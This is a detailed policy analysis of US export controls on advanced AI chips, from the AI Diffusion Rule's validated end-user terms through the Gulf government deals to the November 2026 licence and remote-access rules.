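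If the operator never intended to expand, its supplier could have applied for an ordinary licence instead. The 19 paragraphs did not apply to such a licence, although BIS could have attached its own conditions. The order would have used about 40 per cent of Malaysia's country allocation. An ordinary licence might have been the better choice for a company that applied early.

### What compliance might have cost

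There is little public evidence on what validation cost firms. BIS used an average of 29.6 minutes for each submission made through its main licensing system. That average covers the form but not the work an applicant had to do first, which included preparing plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting, incident response and export compliance. BIS did not analyse the effect on small businesses, because the law did not require it to for this kind of rule.

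BIS gave firms an extra eight months to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which suggests it knew that few data centres were close to meeting them. It is not known whether that was long enough.

Industry comments add little about what a data centre would have had to spend. The docket of BIS (2025) showed 67 comments when the comment period closed in May 2025. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, had filed a month early to influence the new administration. It quoted President Trump's warning about "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", which is a general complaint about the rule and gives no cost estimate.

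Shortly before the rule was published, the American cloud company Oracle objected in a post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), that FedRAMP High was designed for sensitive government data. It argued that thousands of commercial data centres outside the United States, and most of those inside it, had no reason to meet the standard. Oracle had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its factual point is sound, since an ordinary commercial data centre would not have been built or audited to this level.

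The Johor operator might still have been able to afford the direct expense. At a commonly reported price of about $25,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost roughly $500 million. Even if guards, building work and audits came to an illustrative $25 million, they would add only 5 per cent to that. Lost Chinese customers and months of delay could easily have cost more than these measures.

The standard could also have changed after a firm had paid to meet it. FedRAMP launched a consolidated set of rules in June 2026, according to its *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). A validated firm in Malaysia would have had to follow revisions to an American procurement scheme that it otherwise had no part in.

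### American rules in other countries' data centres

Hughes Hubbard & Reed described the bargain as companies "voluntarily subjecting themselves to U.S. extraterritorial jurisdiction" in return for access to advanced AI. The firm also thought BIS had designed the rule to make them choose between American and Chinese suppliers. It was advertising compliance services at the time, so it had reason to make the task sound serious, but the text of paragraph 3 supports both observations. The choice was only partly voluntary, because a middle-tier company that declined the terms had to compete for a share of its country's allocation, while its validated rivals could each buy several times as much.

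Critics could also argue that the terms favoured American cloud companies. The largest of them already ran FedRAMP High services for the US government, so they knew the auditors and had written most of the procedures. They did not have to give BIS a list of their customers, and they could store controlled model weights in Malaysia, which a Malaysian-owned firm could not do. Oracle's complaint weakens this argument, though. American companies had built their government services in separate, specially secured facilities, so their commercial data centres abroad would have needed much of the same work as anyone else's.

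The case for strict security is that a cluster of 20,000 H100s is a target for foreign governments. An intruder who took control of it could misuse computing power that BIS was trying to keep from China, and might steal many customers' models and data. Ordinary commercial security is designed mainly to stop criminals, who have less money and patience than an intelligence service. This argument had support in both parties. Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports a letter in which Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, conceded that the rule was "overly complicated and burdensome" but asked the Trump administration to keep "strong, robust security requirements on overseas facilities" in its replacement.

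The danger of attack justifies guards, audits, staff checks and limits on who can access the machines. It is a weaker reason to require American auditors, since BIS could have checked and accepted an equivalent foreign standard. It hardly explains why a Malaysian conglomerate had to follow US investment policy, or why a small Chinese shareholding mattered more in a company listed in Kuala Lumpur than in one listed in New York. Those terms served the wider aim of separating validated firms from China's technology industry. A government may reasonably pursue that aim, but the US was asking a Malaysian company to bear the burden as a condition of buying chips.

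## Government agreements and the Gulf's chip licences

After the US dropped the tiers in May 2025, sellers continued to ship chips without a licence to Malaysia, Singapore, Poland and most of the middle tier, unless the buyer belonged to a company from an embargoed country. In the Gulf, where AI chips had needed licences since 2023, the US government settled the largest sales in talks with the governments of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and, later, Qatar.

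### What BIS enforced after May 2025

BIS said it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule because it would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that sells data on trade and sanctions risks. Under Secretary Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping it from adversaries.

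The European reaction showed that the diplomatic complaint was well founded. The claim about innovation is harder to judge because the rule never took effect. Neither reason applied well to the Gulf, where buyers had stood to gain from the rule.

American technology companies welcomed the change. Nextgov reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate committee that the aim should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though he accepted the need for some guardrails. Lisa Su, the head of chip designer AMD, asked for "simple rules that can be easily applied". Most buyers got rules close to what she described, but Gulf buyers did not.

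Kharon summarised three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. In one, BIS warned exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese companies with links to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In another, it warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of US controls. The third listed 11 warning signs of diversion and seven checks for sellers, such as finding out who owns the buyer and whether the delivery address is a private home. The guidance left sellers responsible for spotting concealed Chinese buyers, which was the weakness BIS had tried to fix with worldwide licensing.

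The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced only the part it described in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Sellers still needed a licence to ship to a country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. BIS also still enforced the 2023 requirement for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries.

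Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in Country Group D:4, which is based on missile technology concerns. Their buyers therefore needed US permission to get the chips, and the US government could ask for investment or security promises in return. A Malaysian company that could buy chips freely had little reason to offer either.

### From the May 2025 agreements to the November approvals

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, President Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a data centre of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, a state-backed technology group in Abu Dhabi, would lead the project with American partners. The project was based on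 a new framework between the two governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership".

The UAE expected to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips under the preliminary agreement, according to the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42's partners in the first data centre, Stargate UAE, include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The research firm TrendForce estimated that this much power could run about 1,400 of Nvidia's GB300 servers, or 100,000 chips, according to The New Arab.

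Saudi Arabia made its own agreement during the same presidential tour. The main buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Nvidia planned to sell it 18,000 GB300s to start.

These agreements did not authorise any shipments, so exporters still had to obtain licences. American cloud companies got theirs before G42 did. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had received licences in September to send Nvidia chips to the UAE. The chips were equivalent to 60,400 A100s, an older model, or roughly 19,000 H100s in arithmetic speed.

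G42 and Humain received their approvals on 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

The GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, counting one processor per GB300 and using its fastest, 4-bit arithmetic. Each approval therefore came to about 2.1 billion TPP, the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s. That was more than two and a half times the country allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for all unvalidated buyers in the UAE. But it was close to the limit for a single validated firm, which would have been 1.9 billion TPP in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.7 billion in the second. If G42 had been validated, it could have had roughly as many chips in 2026 and more than twice as many in 2027.

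The approval was also small compared with the campus. By TrendForce's ratio, 35,000 GB300s need about 68 megawatts, a third of the first phase's power. G42's American partners could bring in chips under their own licences, but G42 would have needed further permission to fill the buildings with its own chips.

The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may still have been undecided when it announced the approvals.

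### What arrived in 2026

Humain received its first Nvidia chips within six weeks. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the shipment on 29 December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reported that by the end of August 2026 Humain was also running AMD chips for customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". It is unclear whether the AMD chips counted towards the limit of 35,000, but they could have, because the Commerce Department expressed the limit as an equivalent and did not restrict it to Nvidia's products.

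In October, Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain used GB300s, 84 megawatts would run about 43,000 of them, more than its entire November 2025 approval. The expansion therefore probably depends on further licences, held by either Humain or its customer.

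The UAE's progress was slower. In December 2025, The National (2025) quoted a promise that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. In a statement from about May 2026, quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the UAE said the first batch of approved chips had arrived. But builders finished the two buildings for the 200-megawatt phase only in December 2026, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning, the testing stage before a data centre opens, was only beginning.

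So at least some chips reached the UAE about seven months before the buildings were finished. They may have gone into a completed hall on the campus, another G42 data centre or a warehouse. BIS may well know where they are, but the public cannot check.

According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, the UAE decided to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, fortified sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Dispersal would protect the chips from missiles, but inspectors would have more buildings to visit.

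### Licence-free access for named recipients

In July 2026, BIS went further and let named recipients in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. It moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5. Normally that would have ended the enforced licence requirement for every buyer in the country. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only those on a new list:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
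- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Squire Patton Boggs criticised press coverage that described the change as making chips licence-free for the whole country. A Dubai bank that wanted its own cluster still needed a licence, and so did a Chinese company's Emirati subsidiary. The EAR's separate controls on military and weapons-related uses also still applied.

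The exemption removed the known limit on how many chips G42 can receive, although the unpublished agreement between the governments might set one. Unlike the American companies, G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS explained that if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then, they would have to apply to keep it. It did not define what becoming a US company would involve, which could range from moving a headquarters to selling a controlling stake.

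Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which each had a vote on validated end users, have no formal part in the decision. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new arrangement would end debate within the administration over companies such as G42. Licences for those companies had been contentious, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers.

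Humain has no equivalent exemption. Saudi Arabia remained outside A:5, so the company continued to depend on licences.

In the region's latest deal, reached with Qatar on 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) added the 300,000 for Qatar to more than 200,000 for Israel, but the Israeli figure comes from a sales plan Nvidia announced, not a government agreement.

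The Qatari announcement sets QAI's quota as a number of chips and does not specify a model. If all the chips were GB300s, they would total 6 billion TPP, somewhat more than the 5.1 billion that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a validated firm in 2027. Because the quota is set in chips rather than TPP, it will allow QAI more computing power if it waits for faster chips.

### A negotiated licence compared with validated status

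The table compares the approvals of November 2025 with what G42 or Humain could have sought under the AI Diffusion Rule.

| | Negotiated licence | National validated status |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | US officials, within an agreement between the two governments | End-User Review Committee, by unanimous vote |
| Published criteria | None specific to the deals | 19 paragraphs of conditions, to which BIS could add |
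| Quantity | About 2.1 billion TPP for each company | The same cap for every firm: about 1.9 billion TPP in early 2026, 5.1 billion in 2027 |
| Security terms | "Rigorous", but unpublished | Published, with yearly outside audits and regular reports |
| Price in investment | For the UAE, matching investment in the United States | None, though firms had to follow US limits on investing in China |

Validated end-user status would probably also have required an arrangement between the two governments, which could have been as private as the agreement of May 2025.

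The larger difference was for companies that no government was promoting. A smaller Emirati cloud company could have read the conditions for validated status, worked out what they would cost and asked its government for help. It could still apply for an ordinary licence under the later arrangement, but it could not find out what G42 had promised or whether the same promises would be enough.

Security is the hardest point to compare. G42 may have accepted terms stricter than the 19 paragraphs, especially since Chinese customers were a known concern, or BIS may have dropped the requirements that G42 found most expensive. The Qatari announcement gives slightly more detail than the earlier ones. It mentions rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, but not whether a Chinese company could rent the chips.

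The investment terms are also vague. When BIS upgraded the UAE, it announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the country had reaffirmed its promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The announcement did not specify what had to match, by when, or what would happen to the chip approvals if the money did not arrive. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. Some of that money might have gone to the United States anyway, so the total may overstate how much investment resulted from the licences.

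### The withdrawn draft of early 2026

Early in 2026, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have made parts of these agreements general policy. The rule would have increased requirements with the size of an installation and made the largest purchases conditional on investment in the United States.

The department denied that it was going back to the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which it had rejected as too burdensome. The denial was partly fair, because a draft based on the size of an installation did not have to rank Poland below Spain, as the earlier rule had, and could have set lighter requirements for small buyers in any country. But the earlier rule had also treated small orders leniently and asked more of large buyers. The draft's main new element was the demand for investment.

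That demand for investment in the United States would have changed the purpose of the control. Guards and audits make a data centre in Malaysia more secure, but a Malaysian investment in Texas would not stop chips from leaving Kuala Lumpur. It might still help keep the largest clusters in the United States if it paid for data centres there.

The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, so until November companies in countries that did not already need licences had to meet neither the old quotas nor the new thresholds. Gulf governments continued to negotiate their own terms.

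### What the deals achieved

Supporters of deals can point first to speed. Humain had chips 40 days after its approval, while no data centre is known to have received validated status in the two years after BIS created it. This comparison slightly overstates the deals' advantage, because six months passed between the May agreements and the approvals, and the Commerce Department stopped promoting the validated route. In the UAE, construction then took longer than licensing. Still, deals allowed the US government to change one country's terms without first deciding how to treat 150 others.

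The second advantage of the deals is leverage. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States had published in advance what each validated firm could buy, whereas in the deals it could release chips in batches, ask for investment and make G42's exemption temporary. The April 2027 deadline gives G42 a strong reason to behave well until then. But this leverage shrinks as approvals become permanent, and the July 2026 list gave eight American companies an exemption with no end date.

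A government agreement can also be tailored to a country's circumstances. The UAE is a US defence partner, and BIS cited its help against Iran when it raised the country's status. BIS also acknowledged that "illicit procurement networks" might try to exploit the UAE's links as a shipping hub. It stations an export control officer there and limits the exemption to named recipients, which addresses the risk more precisely than giving the UAE the same allocation as Malta. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, saw the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent for American cooperation on AI. Other countries can use that precedent only if they can read its terms.

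### Secrecy, favouritism and enforcement

The secrecy is a serious problem because it makes it hard to separate national interest from private advantage. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, is the clearest case. BIS announced in July 2026 that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, without explaining why it singled out the company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, noted that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the president's family.

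Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told Reuters that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had also secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. These connections do not prove that anyone traded chips for money, and the UAE's military importance could also explain its treatment. But BIS did not apply published criteria that critics could check MGX against, so the suspicion of a trade is hard to confirm or dismiss.

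The Commerce Department has promised continuing checks in every Gulf deal but has not published the results of any. The July 2026 exemption requires the final recipient and all end users to be on the approved list, but it does not appear to require this of distributors that handle the chips on the way. BIS had banned sales through distributors under the earlier low-volume exception. A note to the list suggests that recipients can take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE. That would make it easier for G42 to spread its chips over several sites, and outsiders would have more trouble telling a planned move from a suspicious one.

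Critics of the Saudi deal point to the kingdom's links with China. Fortune (2025) noted that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that the oil company Aramco has spoken openly about using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The DeepSeek link is weak evidence of a chip risk, because running a Chinese model in Riyadh does not send American chips to China. The defence agreements matter more, since they could bring Chinese military suppliers into contact with companies that use the chips.

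If BIS found a violation, punishing it could also harm the United States. BIS values the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and American companies plan to run many of their chips in Abu Dhabi. Suspending G42 might put some of that investment and those companies' data centres at risk. A validated firm could also have had influential supporters, but revoking its status would not have called into question an investment agreement between two governments.

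## The licence rules in force since November 2026

Under the November 2026 rule, a shipment of advanced AI chips can need a licence because of its destination, the location of the buyer's headquarters or the companies that will use the chips over a network. Most of the former middle tier, including Poland, India, Switzerland and Mexico, faces no licence requirement based on destination, but Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now face one. In any foreign country, a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies can need a licence for its chips.

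BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates security policy) wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Exporters will still have to ask BIS to explain unclear passages.

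### Licences by destination

The older licence requirements apply to Country Groups D:1 (which is based on national security concerns), D:4 and D:5. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as restoring these requirements, which the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed into a worldwide requirement. Little changed for buyers in these countries because BIS had kept enforcing the older requirements, with separate terms for some Gulf recipients.

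The licence requirement for the five additional countries is new. BIS says it selected them because of an "unacceptable risk of diversion". A licence is required to send chips to these countries or to transfer chips within them. A company in Kuala Lumpur that bought H100s in 2025, when no licence was required, can keep using them for Malaysian customers, but it now needs a licence to sell them to another company in Malaysia, unless the buyer is American.

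The Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Neither the Defense Department nor the Energy Department, which each had a vote on validated end users, has to take part. A company planning a data centre in India or Poland therefore cannot be sure it will still be able to buy chips without a licence when the building is ready.

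BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. The foreign companies involved could also be added to the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports. The new rule relies more on penalties than the AI Diffusion Rule did, which offered governments a larger quota for cooperating with the United States.

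BIS's overview of the rule specifies case-by-case review for the remote-access control but gives no review policy for the five countries, so it is still unclear how hard it will be to get a licence for them. Officials may use the policy they already apply to other countries that need licences, or they may treat each country differently. Until BIS clarifies this, a Malaysian buyer cannot count on the presumption of approval that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given it until Malaysia's quota ran out.

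BIS has deleted the low-volume exception, under which a Malaysian university could have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Small buyers in the five countries now need a licence even for eight H100s, just as a company that wants 20,000 does, unless an older exception covers the purchase.

### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Amazon's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive any number of chips in Malaysia without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an American company with universal validated status to place at most 7 per cent of its computing power in Malaysia.

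BIS made reporting a condition of the exclusion. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction under a new section, § 743.10, and a supplier that fails to do so puts the exclusion at risk. The reports are monthly and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026, according to an investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

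In the five countries, the new rule favours only American companies, not those from the rest of the old top tier. A German or Japanese cloud company that wants to build in Malaysia needs a licence, as a Malaysian company does. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the German company would have had a presumption of approval for a licence and could have applied for universal validated status. The new rule is more generous than the old one to Germany's neighbours, since Polish companies can buy chips for Warsaw without a quota.

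The exclusion also has the same weakness as the old test for universal status. Read literally, it covers a company headquartered in California with a parent in Singapore, because either headquarters is enough. A Singapore group might therefore try to qualify by moving a subsidiary's head office to the United States. This would not work for a Chinese group, because a separate rule is based on the ultimate parent.

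### Chinese-owned buyers and the guidance of May 2026

That separate rule is the 2023 headquarters rule, which requires a licence for sales to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever they operate.

The dispute over whether the requirement still applied in 2025 and 2026 arose from the layout of the regulations. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS originally placed the requirement in § 744.23, among its controls on end users, and applied it to both the stronger "a" chips and the weaker "b" chips. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part on "a" chips to § 742.6, in the same paragraph as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a reader could reasonably have concluded that it had suspended the whole paragraph.

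BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS said its non-enforcement policy covered only destination-based requirements, in transactions that did not involve companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. The headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it had never lapsed. On this view, a supplier that sold H100s to a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary without a licence in late 2025 broke the rules, even if it honestly believed BIS had suspended them. The November 2026 rule treats the requirement as existing law and builds on it.

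### Chips for China itself

BIS had already relaxed the rules for some sales to China when it tightened them for Chinese companies abroad. In January 2026, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

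The Federal Register text sets several conditions for case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese recipient must check its own customers, to keep companies that could not lawfully buy the chips from using them remotely.

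BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. A Beijing company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Johor. BIS may have done this to know exactly where the permitted chips were, since a sale to China under a volume cap is easier to track than purchases by subsidiaries in many countries. But the difference is hard to justify on the basis of the chips' danger, because the Chinese government has more control over a data centre in Shanghai than over one in Johor.

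### How the remote-access control works

The headquarters rule covers a Chinese company that buys chips, but until November 2026 the company could usually rent them instead. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS repeated this position in 2014.

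The new control, § 744.24, largely leaves that position in place. It regulates the movement of chips into a data centre, with the licence requirement depending on who will use them there. An exporter, reexporter or transferor needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case.

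The control applies when chips are moved abroad or within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover data centres in the United States. A Shenzhen company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia would not trigger it, but the same contract in Malaysia, Germany or Japan would. The reason may be that American officials can monitor domestic data centres more easily than foreign ones.

As under the Treasury's investment rule, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to investigate. A server supplier that sees a data centre advertising to Chinese AI developers cannot protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone from a D:5 country or Macau.

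Indirect access also counts toward an operator's total. If a Malaysian operator rents chips to a Singapore reseller, which rents them to a developer in Hangzhou, the operator has to include that computing power. The control may not apply to a Singapore start-up with a Chinese minority shareholder, since its headquarters and ultimate parent may both be in Singapore, but the operator would have to check the shareholding to find out.

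The control covers the weaker "b" chips as well as the "a" chips, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also applies however small a product's US content is. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods with little US content under the *de minimis* rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on this exemption if they know of a prohibited use. A controlled chip therefore remains subject to the control when it is built into a foreign server.

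### What 12 million TPP allows

The threshold, about 760 H100s, comes to only about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s, fewer than three of the company's 72-processor racks.

In its summary, BIS presents the control as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips. The threshold is far below the computing power needed for such training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. A limit this low also restricts companies that train modest models or run finished ones for many users. The rule's background section refers to "training or running" advanced models, which matches the threshold better.

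The November 2026 rule is stricter on chip rentals than the one it replaced. Under the earlier rule, a validated data centre in Malaysia could have rented thousands of H100s to a Chinese company to run a chatbot. The same contract now requires a licence.

A low threshold does make the limit harder to evade, because a developer that wants 8,000 chips would have to split them across more small rentals. BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three connected sites in Johor therefore cannot give a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each and stay under the limit.

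The aggregation rule is harder to apply when a customer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No operator is over the limit, and each may be unaware of the others. The customer could try to connect the sites, but training one large model across ordinary internet connections is slow. A finished model is much easier to run across separate sites, because each site can answer different users. The rule may therefore work better against training models than against running them.

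It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. BIS's overview refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's account refers to aggregate access by companies. An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 500 H100s, would be under the limit on the first reading and over it on the second, so the cautious approach is to count all Chinese tenants together.

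TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental contract does not seem to affect whether a company exceeds the threshold. A company that rents 700 H100s all year stays under it, while one that rents 1,000 for a weekend exceeds it, even though the first can do far more computing.

### Later changes and recommender systems

If a data centre had no Chinese customers when its chips arrived but later begins to supply them with more than 12 million TPP, the change of use counts as a transfer. The owner, operator or other party making the change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, an operator could have avoided the licence requirement by waiting until the chips were installed before signing a contract with Chinese customers.

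The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption could matter a good deal commercially because Chinese shopping and video companies run recommender systems for customers worldwide.

Compliance will be difficult to check. The same H100 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model at night, and an operator usually does not see what its tenants compute. A company that rents 3,000 H100s for both purposes would need a way to show that its language-model training stays below the threshold. The operator could put the video ranking on separate machines or require the tenant to certify its use, but certification depends on the tenant's honesty.

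### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that supplied Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

The operator must obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within 90 days. The EAR allow officials up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application, plus extra time for some kinds of delay, so an operator that spent December identifying its customers' owners could do everything correctly and still miss the deadline. It would then have to choose between ending a lawful contract and risking its future supply of chips.

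The legal basis is also open to argument, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A new shipment or a change of use gives BIS a transaction to license. But an operator that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and has served the same Chinese tenant ever since could argue that it is not exporting or transferring anything. It could also argue that BIS had told the industry since 2009 that cloud services were outside the EAR.

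Even if BIS loses that argument, the threat to restrict future exports could be enough to make operators comply, because they regularly replace and add chips. This pressure is strongest on operators that plan to expand and much weaker on those that already have all the chips they want.

The firm also finds it unclear how the 90-day provision fits with the recommender exemption. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

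### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS removed the tiers, the country allocations and the worldwide licence requirement. It also removed the exceptions for top-tier buyers and low volumes, and the controls on model weights, including its claim to jurisdiction over weights trained abroad.

The two surviving parts support the new controls. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing still applies worldwide, which lets BIS regulate a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Germany if a Chinese company will use it remotely. The exception for companies that develop, make or store chips is more useful now that exports to Malaysia and Singapore need licences. Both countries have large semiconductor industries, and without the exception a chip sent to Malaysia for packaging might need a licence before it reached a customer.

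BIS also tightened a separate rule for chip factories. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the factory can show otherwise by one of several routes. The November 2026 rule closes some of these routes for designers in places where AI chips require a licence. A Singapore start-up that has its own chip design made in Taiwan may therefore have more trouble getting the chip back, even if it is too weak to be controlled.

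### Whether Data Center VEU still exists

BIS eliminated the universal and national forms of validated end-user status, along with their quotas and share limits, when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's changes.

It is less clear whether the original programme still exists. BIS created it before the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding the later rule does not necessarily abolish it. BIS could have deleted the programme altogether or restored the 2024 version. Gayed's investor newsletter is too weak and inconsistent a source to settle this point of law. Gayed describes the change both ways, writing in one place that BIS removed the "framework" from § 748.15 and in others that it removed the caps.

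If the 2024 version of the validated end-user programme is back, a Malaysian company should be able to apply for that status, because advanced chips for Malaysia now need a licence. BIS would set conditions for each company individually, with no fixed quota. If BIS deleted the programme, the company can only ask its suppliers to apply for licences.

A company in the five countries should not plan around validated status until BIS confirms that it exists.

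### Three buyers in Malaysia

Suppose three companies each want 20,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia. The first is an American cloud company. The second is a Malaysian operator with only local customers. The third is a Malaysian operator that plans to rent 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer.

| Buyer | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
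|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Universal status, if it had about 266,000 H100s elsewhere; otherwise a licence or national status | No licence | No licence; supplier reports to BIS |
| Malaysian operator | Licence within the country allocation, or national status | No licence | Licence; no quota, but no stated presumption of approval |
| Malaysian operator with Chinese tenant | The same routes; with national status, it could rent chips for running models and training smaller ones | No licence | Licence for Malaysia; remote-access control also applies |

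The American company gains the most because it no longer needs validated status, security audits or a large stock of chips at home. But it is exempt only from the requirement for the five countries, so the remote-access control still applies if it rents more than 760 H100s to a Chinese developer.

The Malaysian operator has lost the freedom it had for most of 2025 and 2026. It may also be worse off than under the AI Diffusion Rule, depending on how BIS reviews applications. Because there is no longer a quota, a lenient review policy could let it buy more chips than under that rule, but a strict one could prevent it from buying any. There is no published standard for it to work towards, and it competes with an American company that can order the same chips immediately.

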